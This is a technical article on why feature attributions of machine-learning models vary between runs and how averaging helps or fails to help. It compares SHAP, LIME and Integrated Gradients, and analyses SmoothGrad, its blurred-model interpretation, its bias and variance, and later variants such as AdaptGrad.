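# Smoothing and ensembling feature attributions to reduce the variance of explanations

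## Attributions and why they vary from run to run

A feature attribution is a vector of scores that measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's outputs. For a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default, the attribution might give existing debt +0.20, income −0.12 and age +0.01. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heat map over the picture. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify automated decisions and to guide the people who review them. Most readers look only at the few features with the largest scores.

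Attribution scores can change even when the prediction stays the same. A small change to the input, a new random seed in training, or a second run of the same explanation software can reorder the top features. Most proposed remedies average attributions over noisy copies of the input, several trained models, or several explanation methods. Whether the average is better than a single explanation depends on where the variation came from and what the reader wants the explanation to describe.

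### Four basic methods

Write $f(x)$ for the output of interest, such as the probability of one class, $d$ for the number of features and $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$. The simplest attribution is the input gradient,

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the slope of the output when feature $i$ moves a little and every other feature stays put. Heat maps of gradients are called saliency maps. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and this can mislead. Suppose the output rises with a single feature from 0 to 1 and then stays flat at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole output.

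Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids that problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline represents "no information", such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat-output example, with a baseline of 0, the feature correctly receives a score of 1.

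SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. A model needs a value for every feature, so the software fills in the "absent" ones from rows $Z$ of a background dataset, usually a sample of the training data, and averages the predictions. For a set $S$ of present features, a coalition, this gives $v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ holds the absent features. The score of feature $i$ is its average effect on this value over all the coalitions it could join:

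$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v_x(S\cup\{i\}) - v_x(S)\big).$$

The weights give every coalition size the same total influence. Completeness holds here too, with the average prediction over the background as the baseline. The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms per feature, or 32,768 for sixteen features, so general-purpose versions such as Kernel SHAP sample the coalitions. For tree-based models, TreeSHAP computes the exact values without summing over every coalition.

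LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many randomly perturbed copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

### Measures of agreement

To say that two attributions differ, one needs a measure of difference, and the choice of measure changes the verdict a good deal. The ones that recur in this literature are:

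- **Top-$k$ overlap.** Take the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each attribution, as sets $A$ and $B$. The overlap is either $|A\cap B|/k$ or the Jaccard index $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. If one of three features changes, the first gives 2/3 and the second 1/2, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.
- **Sign agreement.** This is the share of top-$k$ features that appear in both attributions with the same sign. Signed-set agreement is stricter: it equals 1 if the two top-$k$ sets match completely, signs included, and 0 otherwise. Neither depends on the order within the set.
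- **Rank correlation.** Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. It runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. A swap between the two least important features lowers it exactly as much as a swap between the top two.
- **Signal-to-noise ratio.** For one feature over many runs, this is the absolute mean of its score divided by the standard deviation (some authors square the quotient). If the scores follow a normal distribution and the ratio is 1, the sign of the feature flips in about one run out of six.

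### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. A network built from rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Two nearly identical images can lie on different pieces and have quite different gradients, even though the outputs are almost equal. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call raw saliency maps too noisy to read or trust, and they cite experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which LIME and SHAP explanations also changed notably between very similar inputs. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for the gradient, though, because the gradient at $x$ is exact and computing it again gives the same answer. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, which replaces the exact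 gradient at $x$ with a typical gradient for the neighbourhood.

Explainer noise, by contrast, is sampling error. It arises when the explanation method samples at random, as LIME does to perturb copies of the input and Kernel SHAP does to choose background rows and coalitions. It disappears when the computation is exact. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and found zero variance. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP for logistic regression is also deterministic, so any differences between SHAP explanations of several logistic regressions must come from the models.

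Training noise comes from the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They then compared pairs of networks by their SmoothGrad explanations for the same person. On a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, the average sign agreement in the top five was 0.65, but the top five features and their signs all matched in only 6% of cases. On a dataset about serious payment delinquency with 10 features, the figures were 0.91 and 57%. The team left out weight decay and dropout, which tend to make networks more alike, so these numbers probably overstate the problem for a carefully regularised network. However, they also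 kept the order of the training data fixed, which removes one ordinary source of variation.

Networks like these are an instance of model multiplicity, the existence of several models that perform about equally well but work differently. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Its name goes back to a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$, the best model $f^*$ in the class and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the set is

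$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

The analyst chooses both the class and the tolerance. Retraining with new seeds reaches only the part of the set that one training recipe finds. A different regularisation strength, for example, can lead to other members with other explanations. Explanation multiplicity occurs when equally acceptable runs of training and explaining give different explanations of the same prediction. According to earlier work by Brunet and colleagues, which Ley and colleagues build on, agreement between models on the prediction is a poor guide to whether their explanations agree.

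Attributions also vary with the class of model. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets and compared their SHAP scores on the test rows where all five predicted the same label, about 68% of the total. The mean rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On census data about income, the boosted trees ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest, for people with the same predicted label. One reason is that the SHAP score of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the mean, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so it cannot vary with the values of other features, as it can in a tree model.

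The gap between trees and linear models looks real, but the paper's claim that model class accounts for all of it is too strong. The claim rests on a control experiment in which boosted trees with different seeds agreed perfectly. The default settings use every row and feature at each step, so the seed has almost no effect on boosted trees, and the control is weak evidence about training noise in general. In the same paper, pairs of neural networks had a mean correlation of only 0.552, not far above the 0.509 between neural networks and trees. The logistic regressions were also less accurate (0.792 on average, against 0.818 to 0.827 for the trees), and models that predict the same label can still predict different probabilities.

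The last source of variation is the explanation method. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME measure slightly different things and can give different attributions for the same fixed model. Theory does not establish which method is best. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but the lists differ, and Mucsányi and colleagues regard none of the axioms as indispensable.

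### Separate seeds for training and for explaining

Someone who reruns a whole pipeline and gets a different explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explainer caused the change. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the two sources by giving each its own seed. The model seed controls training and model selection, and the explainer seed controls which background rows SHAP draws. They varied one seed over five runs while holding the other fixed, which gives ten pairs of explanations per test case for each source.

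The team used five kinds of model (decision tree, random forest, boosted trees, a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data) and four datasets. Two datasets are small (German Credit, with 988 rows, and Diabetes, with 392) and two are large (ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, with about 45,000 rows each). SHAP used 100 background rows, a common choice in the software's tutorials. Larger backgrounds need a lot of compute, and even with 100 rows, one configuration on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU without any repeats.

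Changing the model seed generally moved the explanations more than changing the explainer seed on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A plausible reason is that a model trained on 300 to 800 rows depends heavily on chance, while a model trained on 36,000 rows varies less between seeds, which leaves the 100-row background as the main source of variation. With only four datasets, this explanation remains a guess.

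The explainer noise was large in absolute terms. With one trained FT-Transformer held fixed, the set of top three features changed between two runs in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The single most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, against 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. Explanations of confident predictions could also vary. For one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with probability 0.94, no two runs produced the same top three, and the feature for existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. That applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

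The Euclidean distance between the score vectors showed almost none of this variation. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with the distance expected if a fixed total of importance were spread at random, and the share of pairs that exceeded this expected distance rounded to zero in every dataset. When several features have small and nearly equal scores, tiny fluctuations are enough to reorder them. Researchers who report only Euclidean distance can therefore call an explanation stable when its top features are changing.

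The design isolates explainer noise fairly well on three of the datasets. They have at most ten features, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate every coalition, and the main remaining source of randomness is the background sample. On Diabetes, the disagreement rounded to zero once the team used all 313 training rows as the background. The isolation is weaker on German Credit, which has 16 features and so 65,536 possible coalitions. The software used at most 1,024 of them, and the explainer seed did not control that sampling. Even with the full background, the top three features changed in 9 to 13% of comparisons for the two neural models. The study also did not pair every model seed with every explainer seed, so it cannot show whether some trained models are harder to explain consistently than others.

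A larger background reduced the variation between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the rate of changes in the top three features fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Replacing random rows with cluster centres from the K-means algorithm removed most of the variation, but it often changed which features ranked highest. On the same dataset, between 78% and 90% of the K-means explanations, depending on the model, had a different top three from the explanation computed with the full training data as background. For the decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-means and only 6% with random rows.

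### Bias, variance and the effect of averaging

The K-means result is an example of a general split. Let $\phi^*$ be the score one would like to know and $\hat\phi$ the score that a run produces. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi - \phi^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat\phi].$$

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the amount by which the runs miss the target on average. The second is the variance, the scatter of the runs around their own average. Averaging $k$ independent runs, each with variance $\sigma^2$, reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/k$ but leaves the bias unchanged, because the mean has the same expected value as a single run.

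Averaging also reduces variance less when the runs are correlated. If any two runs have correlation $r$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is $\sigma^2\big(r + (1-r)/k\big)$, which never falls below $r\sigma^2$. Runs are normally correlated when their models are trained on overlapping samples of one dataset. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, correct for this by replacing the factor $1/k$ in the estimated variance with $1/k + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. With 15 refits and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the factor rises from 0.07 to 0.32. Without the correction, their confidence intervals contained the true value far too rarely.

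The same paper gives a clear example of bias that averaging does not remove. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values in a wine quality dataset, filled each gap with the column mean, and averaged the explanations of 15 refitted models. Alcohol was the most important feature in the complete data, but the averaged explanations drastically underestimated its importance. In their simulations, the bias was almost the same for any number of refits.

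The variance itself has two parts, which correspond to the two seeds. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derive the split for partial dependence curves, which plot a model's average prediction against the value of one feature. One part is the variance between trained models, and the other is the variance from estimating the curve on a finite sample, which falls in proportion to one over the sample size. For attributions, let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance from training and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance from the explainer. The average over $M$ trained models with $R$ explainer runs each then has variance

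$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{MR}.$$

Suppose the explainer and training each contribute a variance of 1, and we can compute 20 explanations. Averaging 20 runs on one model gives a variance of 1.05, because rerunning the explainer doesn't reduce training noise. Averaging one run on each of 20 models gives a variance of 0.10.

### What an explanation may be about

All of this presupposes a target $\phi^*$, and there are three common ones.

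The target may be **one deployed model**. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's actual model did with her data. Explainer noise is error in this case, so averaging it away improves the explanation. Training noise is not error, because the other models that training might have produced played no part in her case. If explanations vary between independently trained models with variance $\sigma_T^2$, the average explanation over $k$ other models has an expected squared distance of $\sigma_T^2(1 + 1/k)$ from the deployed model's explanation. This distance falls only to $\sigma_T^2$ as $k$ grows, whereas an exact explanation of the deployed model has a distance of zero.

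The target may be **the training procedure**, meaning the average explanation over all the models it could produce. This suits a team that retrains every month and wants to know which features will stay important. The natural way to estimate this target is to average the explanations of several retrained models, and the error shrinks as the number of models grows. But the target need not resemble the explanation of any single model.

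Or the target may be **the relationship in the data**, the explanation one would get from the true function $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ that links features to outcomes. Scientists who use a model to learn about a disease or a market usually want this. Averaging over retrained models helps here too, but it can't remove the bias of the learning method. If two features matter only in combination, a logistic regression without an interaction term will misrepresent their roles in every refit, and averaging a thousand refits will reduce the variance without correcting that error.

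## How averaging gradients over noisy inputs works

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced the averaging of gradients over noisy inputs to clean up the saliency maps of image classifiers. It needs no retraining and works on any model that has gradients. The procedure is:

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the model's score for the class it predicted.
2. Draw one random number per input feature from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add these numbers to the input $x$.
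3. Compute the gradient of the output at this noisy copy.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients, then average them feature by feature.

In symbols,

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The user sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples $n$. With 50 samples, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient.

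### The 2017 study

Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They gradually changed an image, by so little that the first and last versions looked identical, and the network classified every version correctly. But the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated sharply along the way. The team conjectured that such small-scale fluctuations cause the speckle in saliency maps, and that a local average of the gradient would be more informative about the network than the gradient at any one point.

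"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compares maps of five gazelle photographs at different noise levels, with 50 samples for each map. The noise level $\sigma$ is given as a share of the input range, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. A level of 10 to 20% gave clear maps that kept the structure of the image, although the best level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference to the maps.

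The evidence that the maps were better was also visual. The team inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. The gain was largest for objects on a plain background. In pictures of two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the team judged that SmoothGrad separated the evidence for the two classes better than the other methods did. Adding noise to the training images as well made the maps even cleaner.

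This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers judged the maps themselves and reported no scores. A map's appearance also depends on display choices unrelated to the network. For the photographs, the researchers took absolute values of the gradients. They also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. A sharp map can also be uninformative. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps in the study when it worked. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a later experiment in which guided backpropagation's maps looked much the same after the experimenters randomized the network's weights.

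Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the speckle was an artefact or a true description of a network that relies on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested this by replacing a 10-by-10 corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with random values. The corner carried no information about the label, yet the trained network had nonzero gradients there. They attribute this to networks passing irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out, which is a different cause from sharp local swings.

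If they are right, averaging solves only part of the problem. It cancels the score of an irrelevant pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign between noisy copies, but no amount of averaging removes a steady gradient on an irrelevant pixel.

### The gradient of a blurred model

The quantity that SmoothGrad estimates has an exact description. Define a blurred version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the average of the original outputs around $x$:

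$$\tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

This operation is a convolution of $f$ with a Gaussian. With two input dimensions it is the Gaussian blur of image-editing software, applied to the surface of model outputs and not to a picture. To find the slope of the blurred model, move $x$ by a small step $h$ in one feature. The blurred output changes by the average of $f(x+h+\varepsilon) - f(x+\varepsilon)$. Divide by $h$ and let $h$ shrink, and each difference becomes a partial derivative at a noisy copy. So

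$$\nabla \tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The SmoothGrad average approaches the right-hand side as $n$ grows. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove this identity in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. SmoothGrad therefore explains the deployed model only approximately, but with enough samples it exactly explains a different, blurred model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups it with methods that explain a smooth surrogate of the model.

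Swapping the derivative and the average is valid only under certain conditions. Sarpong and Commey require that the gradient grow no faster than a polynomial, which holds for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). The model's output must also have no jumps. For example, a model that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has zero gradient everywhere except at the threshold, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while the blurred model has a slope of about 4 at the threshold when $\sigma = 0.1$. A decision tree's output changes only through such jumps, so SmoothGrad returns zero for every feature.

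A second formula for the same quantity, known as Stein's lemma, avoids the problem:

$$\nabla \tilde f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

It uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for models with jumps and models whose gradients the user cannot obtain. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that estimates based on it are unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original.

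Stein's formula also connects SmoothGrad with LIME. If we fit a linear function to the model's outputs at copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, the least-squares slope for each feature is the covariance between its noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise, which is the expression above. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives closed forms for the large-sample limits of SmoothGrad and of C-LIME, a version of LIME that samples this way. So in the limit, SmoothGrad scores are the slopes of the best linear approximation to the model over a Gaussian neighbourhood. Unlike SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, they generally lack completeness.

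The blurred model is much smoother than the original. According to *SmoothHess* (2023), a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU network can be differentiated any number of times, even though the original has kinks. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that if the model's slope never exceeds $L$, its blurred gradient changes by at most $L/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the bound. The bound covers only stability, so a blurred gradient that satisfies it can still misdescribe the model.

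### Two worked functions

Two functions of a single feature show what the average gets right and wrong. Both use noise with $\sigma = 0.1$.

The wavy function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line of slope 1 with small, rapid ripples. Its gradient, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, ranges from −4 to 6, so it can have the opposite sign to the overall trend. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths. The averaged gradient is therefore 1 to four decimal places at every $x$.

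An actual run of SmoothGrad does much worse than that. The individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the mean of 50 has a standard error of $3.5/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.5. One run may return 0.5 and the next 1.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 1,250 samples. SmoothGrad removes the raw gradient's dependence on the precise position of $x$, but it introduces explainer noise, which the raw gradient doesn't have because it is exact. Fifty samples may still be too few for somebody who needs the top five features, even though maps stop changing visibly at that point, because a viewer can overlook single-pixel fluctuations that would reorder a ranking.

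The **ramp** is $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, the function that a single ReLU computes. At $x = -0.05$, both the output and the gradient are 0. A noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if the noise exceeds 0.05, which happens with probability 0.31, so the expected gradient over noisy copies is 0.31. The standard error of the average is 0.07 with 50 samples and below 0.01 with 5,000, but the average converges to 0.31 rather than to the gradient of 0 at the original input.

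In the wavy example, the error comes from sampling and falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. In the ramp example, it comes from smoothing bias, the difference between the slopes of the blurred model and the deployed model. This bias depends on the noise level, so taking more samples doesn't reduce it. These two errors correspond to the variance and bias in the previous section's decomposition, with the deployed model's gradient at $x$ as the target.

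Less noise is not a free improvement either, as the exact blurred slopes show:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Wavy function, lowest to highest slope | Ramp, slope at $x=-0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −4 to 6 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −2.03 to 4.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Noise of 0.02 barely changes the ramp but removes only about 40% of the swing in the ripples' slope, which can still have the wrong sign. Noise of 0.1 flattens the ripples and distorts the ramp. A real network contains structure at many scales, so a single noise level will be too small for some of it and too large for the rest.

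The value 0.31 is wrong as the slope of the deployed model at exactly $-0.05$, but right as a measure of how the output typically responds to changes of about 0.1. For the second purpose, the raw gradient of 0 is misleading because the output starts to rise a short distance away. The same distinction applies to the wavy function at $x = 0$, where the raw gradient is 6 and the blurred one is 1.

One early theoretical paper reached a conclusion that these examples contradict. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average in a Taylor series. Writing $g_i$ for the raw gradient with respect to feature $i$, the series begins

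$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[g_i(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx g_i(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 g_i}{\partial x_j^2}(x) + \dots$$

SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient. The series is the Gaussian blur written out term by term, and the higher derivatives do the smoothing. The contrary conclusion was based on the series having no separate term for smoothing. For the wavy function at $x=0$, the terms begin 6, −62.5, 390.6. They grow very large before they cancel and leave 1, so the first few are useless as an approximation.

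For the ramp, every derivative of the slope at $-0.05$ is zero, so the series gives 0 instead of the correct 0.31. The theorem assumes a function with several continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that smooth functions can approximate networks closely. Such functions can match a network's outputs, but they need very large higher derivatives near each kink, so a short series is unreliable there too.

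### Squares, variances and absolute values

Some widely used variants keep the noisy copies and change the way they combine the gradients. SmoothGrad-squared squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines, takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies:

$$\phi^{\text{SQ}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_i(x+\varepsilon_k)^2, \qquad \phi^{\text{Var}}_i(x) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[g_i(x+\varepsilon_k)\big].$$

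The mean of the squares of a set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. SmoothGrad-squared therefore equals the VarGrad score plus the square of the SmoothGrad score. Neither SmoothGrad-squared nor VarGrad retains the sign of a feature's effect.

On the wavy function, SmoothGrad converges to 1 and VarGrad to 12.5, so SmoothGrad-squared converges to 13.5. Over 90% of the squared score comes from the ripples, which SmoothGrad was designed to average away. On the ramp at $-0.05$, VarGrad gives 0.21 and SmoothGrad-squared gives 0.31.

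VarGrad measures how much the gradient changes near the input and ignores the gradient's size. For $f(x) = 100x$ it returns exactly 0, although the feature strongly affects the output. Seo and colleagues proved more generally that the series for VarGrad contains higher derivatives but no first-order gradient term. VarGrad would also return zero for every feature if applied to the linear score of a logistic regression.

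Taking absolute values before averaging has a similar effect. On the wavy function, the average absolute gradient is about 3.2, compared with a trend of 1. Sarpong and Commey note that this version no longer corresponds to the blurred model, because an average of absolute values differs from the absolute value of an average. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, only discards the sign. The order is not always clear in published descriptions, and Sarpong and Commey's formula for SmoothGrad puts the absolute value inside the average.

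Users may not know which variant of SmoothGrad they are running. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-squared as an unpublished variant that was nevertheless the default in the public SmoothGrad code. A study that reports "SmoothGrad" maps from that code may therefore have used the squared version. The difference matters because the squared and variance versions did far better than plain SmoothGrad in the paper's tests.

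### The shape of the noise

Nothing in the argument for the blurred model requires a Gaussian. Wang and colleagues also average gradients over a uniform distribution around the input, a method they call Uniform Gradient, and the same identity holds. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, give the general form. Let $K$ be a kernel, a weighting function that integrates to 1, and let $q$ be the probability density from which the software draws its samples $t_k$. The estimate is

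$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x - t_k)\,\frac{K(t_k)}{q(t_k)}.$$

The ratio corrects for drawing samples from a distribution other than the kernel. If $K$ and $q$ are the same Gaussian, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and converges to the gradient blurred with $K$. The formula also covers NoiseGrad if the noise is added to the model's weights instead of its inputs.

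The kernel $K$ alone determines the value to which the average converges, while the sampling density $q$ determines how fast it converges. On the ramp at $-0.05$, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 0.31, and a uniform kernel that reaches 0.1 to each side gives 0.25. Taking more samples will not make these values agree, because they are slopes of different blurred models. A better choice of $q$ could reduce the sampling error for a given kernel, but the paper sets $q$ equal to $K$ throughout and leaves other choices to later work.

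"Axiomatization" is too strong a word for what the paper does. The axioms for SHAP single out one method, whereas Zhou and colleagues put existing methods into one formula without establishing which kernel is correct. They also require a kernel to have compact support, meaning that it is zero beyond some distance, and wrongly state that the Gaussian qualifies, when in fact it is positive everywhere. The identity for the Gaussian still holds, because the derivation above never uses compact support.

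The slip matters more for another of their five kernels, the Cauchy distribution, which they call the Poisson kernel. Its tails are so heavy that the average output of a ReLU network can be infinite under it. When that happens, there is no blurred model to explain, even though the average gradient is still finite.

The shape of the kernel made little difference in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. When applied to the input, the five kernels scored between 0.675 and 0.704 on localization, the agreement between the map and the labelled position of the object. The Gaussian scored highest, and the raw gradient scored 0.641. On sparseness, which is higher for maps that concentrate their scores on few pixels, all five did worse than the raw gradient (0.508 to 0.520, against 0.559). Zhou and colleagues were not trying to identify the best kernel, and these figures give little reason to abandon the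 Gaussian.

### Noise outside the valid input range

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so adding Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, can push them out of range. A pixel at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 falls below zero in 31% of samples when $\sigma = 0.1$. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), members of the same group at Wuhan University, start from this problem in their follow-up, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. They drew 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at the 20% noise level. Every photograph produced some values outside the dataset's range, and 12.62% of all sampled pixel values fell outside it. They call the result "inherent noise" because it remains however many samples one takes. In the terms used above, it is part of the smoothing bias.

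Their method, AdaptGrad, gives every pixel its own noise level. For a pixel with value $x_i$ and a confidence level $c$, which they set to 0.95,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min\big(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|\big)}{\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erfinv}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)},$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function. At $c = 0.95$ the denominator is about 2.24, so the standard deviation is a little under half the distance to the nearer end of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22 and a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045. In the paper's worked example, with pixel values spread evenly over the range, the expected share of samples outside it is 15.96% for SmoothGrad and 1.42% for AdaptGrad.

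Under this formula, a pure black or pure white pixel gets no noise, and pictures of handwritten digits consist mostly of such pixels. The noise level also varies with the input, so AdaptGrad blurs the model with a different kernel for each input. The score is the gradient of that blurred model at the input. Two similar images with different brightness therefore receive explanations of slightly different models.

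The measured gains are modest. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, sparseness was 0.542 for the raw gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad, and the order was the same on two other networks. Zhou and colleagues note that such measures assess an explanation only indirectly. The comparison also has a confounder, the noise level. With evenly spread pixel values, AdaptGrad's noise level averages about 11% of the range. If the SmoothGrad baseline kept the 20% that the paper uses elsewhere, part of the difference may come from the lower noise rather than from how AdaptGrad treats the edges of the range. SmoothGrad at about 11% would have been a more informative control, and by the paper's reasoning it would place roughly 9% of samples out of range instead of 16%.

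A noisy copy can look unrealistic even if its values stay within the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 input values. Noise of 0.1 on each value moves the image a distance of about 39, as far as brightening every value by 0.1 would, and almost every copy lies at about that distance. The average therefore covers grainy images some way from the original, which may be unlike any in the model's training data. AdaptGrad has the same weakness.

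### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up pixel-level maps of training influence, with noise of 5 to 20% of the input range and about 50 samples, close to the 2017 settings. The paper also repeats the 2017 caveat that the noise in the raw maps might reflect real features of the model. The earlier *SmoothHess* extends the idea from gradients to second derivatives, which describe how pairs of features interact. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and therefore useless for this purpose, so the method uses those of the blurred network, which it estimates using only gradients at noisy copies of the input.

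Other work tries to get the benefit of smoothing without sampling. A ReLU has a slope of 0 when closed and 1 when open. For a single ReLU, Gaussian blurring turns this jump in slope into a gradual S-shaped curve, which is why the ramp had a slope of 0.31 on the closed side. One can use such a curve directly in the backward pass. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Dombrowski and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, in which replacing the ReLUs with softplus, a rounded version of the ramp, gave gradients close to the original network's SmoothGrad scores.

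*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) introduces Semantic Pullbacks, which soften the gates in deep networks with a closed formula and so need no repeated runs. This eliminates the sampling error of the wavy example but not the bias, since softened gates still describe something other than the deployed network. In a deep network, softening each gate separately also differs from blurring the whole function, so the scores may not match those of SmoothGrad. The paper treats the approaches as complementary and combines them in SmoothPullback.

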